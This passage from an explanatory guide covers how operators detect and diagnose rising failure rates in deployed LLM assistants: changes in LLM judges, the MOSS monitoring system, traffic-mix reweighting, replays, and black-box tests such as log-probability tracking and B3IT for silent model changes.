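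The number of anchors strongly affects whether the monitor detects a change in the judge. In one test, the judge was switched from one Gemini model to another that was more lenient by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five interactions, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 interactions, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

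A lenient judge cannot set off an alarm for falling quality, so a stricter judge is a better test of whether the monitor blames the right cause. On the first dataset, stricter instructions lowered most of the judge's scores and often triggered the main alarm. In 120 runs, half of which also contained a real fault in the system, the monitor blamed the system alone 29 times with a waiting period of 50 interactions and 10 times with a period of 300. Waiting longer prevents needless rollbacks but delays the response to a real fault. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every interaction.

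When both alarms go off within the waiting period, the monitor reports only a change in the judge, but the system may have changed too. To check, the operator still has to score recent outputs by hand or with the old judge. The human scores can also go out of date if the standard for a good answer changes.

Comparing average scores can miss some changes in a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 had a more serious problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each and could list their flaws.

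Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can recalibrate them. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge. If the judge no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the operator should not use it. Their test needs about 200 calls to the judge. They chose its thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test also gave a fitting diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

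The stored outputs should resemble live traffic. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the test set, where half the proposals had been chosen because they were clean or flawed, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool of proposals, a difference that could be due to chance.

If a judge starts to pass nearly everything, the failure rate falls, and a monitor that tests only for increases raises no alarm. Operators should therefore rescore the stored set on a schedule as well as after an alarm.

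### MOSS: comparing each run with two baselines

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system from the US retailer Target. Every four hours, OpenAI's o3 model scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less counts as an alert. On every run, the system records which model gave the scores, the mean and median scores, the alert rate and the number of recommendations for each recommendation strategy, such as substitutes or bundles. It then makes two comparisons.

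| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| Current run with the last 7 days (about 42 runs) | Mean score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5 points, or up 25 percentage points |
| Last 7 days with the last 30 days | Mean score down 1 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Down 2 points, or up 20 percentage points |

A rise of 2 points in the mean score also triggers an alert, because a sudden rise in a stable system is more likely to be a data error than a real improvement. The monitoring system suppresses all these alerts until its oldest baseline record is at least three days old.

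Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgment and have not measured false alarms or detection delay. The thresholds look too high for slow drift. If the alert rate rose by half a percentage point a day, it would be 15 points higher after a month. But the midpoints of the two longer windows are only 11.5 days apart, so the difference between their alert rates would settle at about 5.8 points, which is too small to trigger a warning.

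The history also can't show whether the judge changed or the recommendations got worse, since both lower the scores. Nesen and colleagues intend the history to be used alongside regular rescoring of a fixed set, which would detect a change in the judge even if the average score on live traffic stayed the same.

### A change in the traffic

An assistant's failure rate can rise because its tasks get harder, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed. Suppose it fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 10% to 40% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

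To remove this effect, the operator can give each task type a fixed weight $w_k$, usually its share of traffic in the baseline, and compute

$$R = \sum_k w_k\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the current failure rate for task type $k$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 1.9% both before and after the change in traffic. If failures on easy tasks had also risen, from 1% to 2%, the overall rate would be 5.2% and $R$ would be 2.8%. The traffic cannot explain that rise of 0.9 points in $R$.

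Fixed weights can also reveal a fault that easier traffic hides. Suppose the failure rate rises by half on both kinds of task, to 1.5% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, while hard tasks shrink from 10% to 3% of traffic. The overall rate stays at 1.9%, but $R$ rises to 2.85%.

The monitoring data from Target show how much the mix of recommendations can affect the overall alert rate. In one run, the alert rate was 13.0% for the 461 substitute recommendations and 38.5% for the 247 bundle recommendations. If the two counts had been swapped, the overall alert rate would have been about 31.5% instead of 28.4%, with no change in any strategy.

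The weighted rate becomes noisy when a task type is rare. In 1,000 conversations with the original mix, $R$ has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. If hard tasks fall to 1% of traffic, only ten conversations account for a tenth of the weight, and the standard error rises to about 1 point. A task type that was not in the baseline has no weight, so the operator has to examine it separately.

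Fixed weights correct only for differences that the log records. Suppose the tasks logged as "easy" include some awkward ones, such as questions about two orders at once. These make up 5% of the easy tasks and fail 10.5% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time, which gives the overall 1%. If their share grows to 20%, the failure rate on easy tasks rises to 2.5% and $R$ rises from 1.9% to 3.25%, again with no change in the assistant.

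Users also adapt to the system. Customers who find that the assistant handles refunds well may bring it more complicated ones, which makes it look worse. A fault can also change the traffic. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a delivery may return with a refund dispute. Fixed weights would then remove part of the damage from the measured rate.

A replay avoids these problems by keeping the requests fixed. The operator sends a few hundred stored requests from the baseline period to the current system and has the same judge mark the old and new responses.

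### The software around the model

If the replay shows that the system has become worse, the operator can restore one component at a time, such as the prompt, a tool or the search index, and run the replay again after each change. The replay has to reproduce the conditions of real use. For instance, Anthropic's deletion bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

To check whether a new version caused a set of failures, an operator needs to rerun the failed requests on both the old and new versions. Suppose the operator collects 100 recent failures and reruns them only on the old version, where 50 now pass. This doesn't prove that the new version is at fault, because if each of those requests fails half the time on the new version, it would also pass about 50 of them on a second attempt.

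Grouping failures by their attributes is often faster than restoring components. Nesen and colleagues describe a case where alerts were concentrated among rarely viewed products in a few categories. Their team traced the problem to an error in one step of the algorithm that finds related products. These products had so little traffic that the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in overall click or sales figures.

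In another case, a page that suggested products to buy together offered an adult horror novel to people looking at a children's board book. The judge gave high scores to items from the same series and very low scores to the items that filled the remaining places, so the fault was in the source of those extra items. On 99 products, the alert rate was 41.6% with the old algorithms and 9.8% with newer ones. The newer algorithms also suggested only about a third as many items, which probably made a low alert rate easier to achieve.

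### Testing whether the model has changed

Operators who run their own model can check whether its files have changed. Those who use a provider's interface have to infer a change from the model's responses. All the tests below need responses from before the change, so an operator has to start collecting them before an alarm occurs.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behaviour. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025. The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring program gives the responses scores $b$ and $b'$ between 0 and 1. A gambler bets that the scores differ systematically, and each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

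$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts, so the bets improve as scores accumulate. The divisor reduces the payout of each bet, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the behaviour has changed by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. As in the earlier betting tests, the auditor reports a change when the gambler's money has grown 20-fold, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

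For pass-or-fail marks, the distance that $\varepsilon$ limits is always smaller than the difference between the two failure rates. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore permits a rise of at least one percentage point. If the two models' failures are independent, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 860 prompts with no tolerance and the best possible bets from the start.

Richter and colleagues trained three open models further to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in toxicity in almost 80% of trials even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. The test also distinguished Llama 3 from a model that was much better at translation in nearly all of 32 trials after 100 prompts.

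An auditor can set the tolerance by measuring how far a change they consider harmless moves the scores. Richter and colleagues set it to the distance that Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed the random sampling setting. The test still flagged all five versions that they had trained on unrelated tasks. However, the test needs a reliable score for the behaviour, and it can miss a change that affects only a few unusual prompts.

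Log-probability tracking detects a change in the model without scoring any behaviour. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The returned values vary slightly between identical requests because of server load and hardware, so the test averages them for each token over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the responses between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

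Across 290 altered versions of five open models, an altered model had a larger difference than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The test could often detect a single step of further training. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions did slightly worse (87.8%). Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the test at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. No provider confirmed any, although one replied that it makes changes regularly. The main limitation is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

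B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) works without them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, but a border input can give either of the two because tiny variations in the calculation change which one ranks first. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing in the replies.

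To find border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It then samples up to five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples these prompts three times each and compares the replies with the reference. If two replies to a prompt are equally likely, all three samples will match by chance 25% of the time, so one prompt is not enough. With five such prompts, every prompt would give three matching replies by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

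In tests on altered open models, B3IT ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only output tokens reached 88% and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so the results may not hold for the most expensive models.

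The monitoring covered a smaller, earlier set of 53 endpoints, checked once a day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven have no direct confirmation.

| Test | Access needed | Cost of hourly checks for a year | What a positive result means |
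|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-shift audit | Responses from both models and a score for the behaviour | Not reported | The chosen behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | The model or the system that runs it has changed |
| B3IT | Output tokens at a low temperature | $2.20 | The model or the system that runs it has changed |

An operator who has stored only text can also compare writing style. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, distinguished between language models using features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Their method needs large samples, and they used 2,000 generated reviews per OpenAI model.

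### When a changed model is not the cause

A change in a model's outputs may be harmless. One change found by log-probability tracking altered the text of the tokens but left their probabilities the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. A more sensitive test will find more changes that make no difference to users.

The timing is still useful evidence. The two field studies imply about 0.9 and 2.4 model changes per endpoint a year, so the chance of one in a given week is 2% to 5%. If a model change and a rise in failures happen in the same week, coincidence is possible but not very likely. A replay can then show whether the new responses are worse.

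An unchanged model can also fail more often when it gets new tasks. Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions, and the assistant fails on 20% of questions about them because nobody has given it the terms. If these questions make up 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to 2.8%. Every test of the model would correctly show no change, but the shop would still need to fix these failures for its customers.

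### Rolling back, investigating or accepting the change

After the checks, the operator has to decide what to do and keep a record of the decision.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A recent change is the likely cause, and the operator can reverse it safely | The versions before and after, the evidence, the time of the rollback, and the failure rate that would show it has worked |
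| Investigate | The rise is real, but its cause is unclear | The checks so far and their results, the person responsible, the next review date, and the failure rate that would force a rollback |
| Accept and set a new baseline | The cause is clear, and the new failure rate is tolerable or unavoidable | The cause, the old and new rates, who accepted the change and why, and the dates that the new baseline covers |

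A rollback also tests the suspected cause. If the true failure rate goes from 4% back to 2%, it takes about 470 conversations on average for the results to be 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. The operator should compare conversations after the rollback with those between the alarm and the rollback, because the ones that triggered the alarm tend to overstate the failure rate.

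The old baseline should stay in place during an investigation. If the provider has replaced the model and the old version is no longer available, the operator may have to adjust the prompt or switch to another provider.

A change can still harm customers after the shop accepts it. If harder tasks have raised the failure rate from 1.9% to 4.6%, the shop has nothing to roll back, but more than twice as many customers get a bad answer. It might send hard tasks to its staff instead. If it accepts the higher rate, the new baseline should include a separate failure rate for each task type, so that the next change in traffic is easier to recognise.
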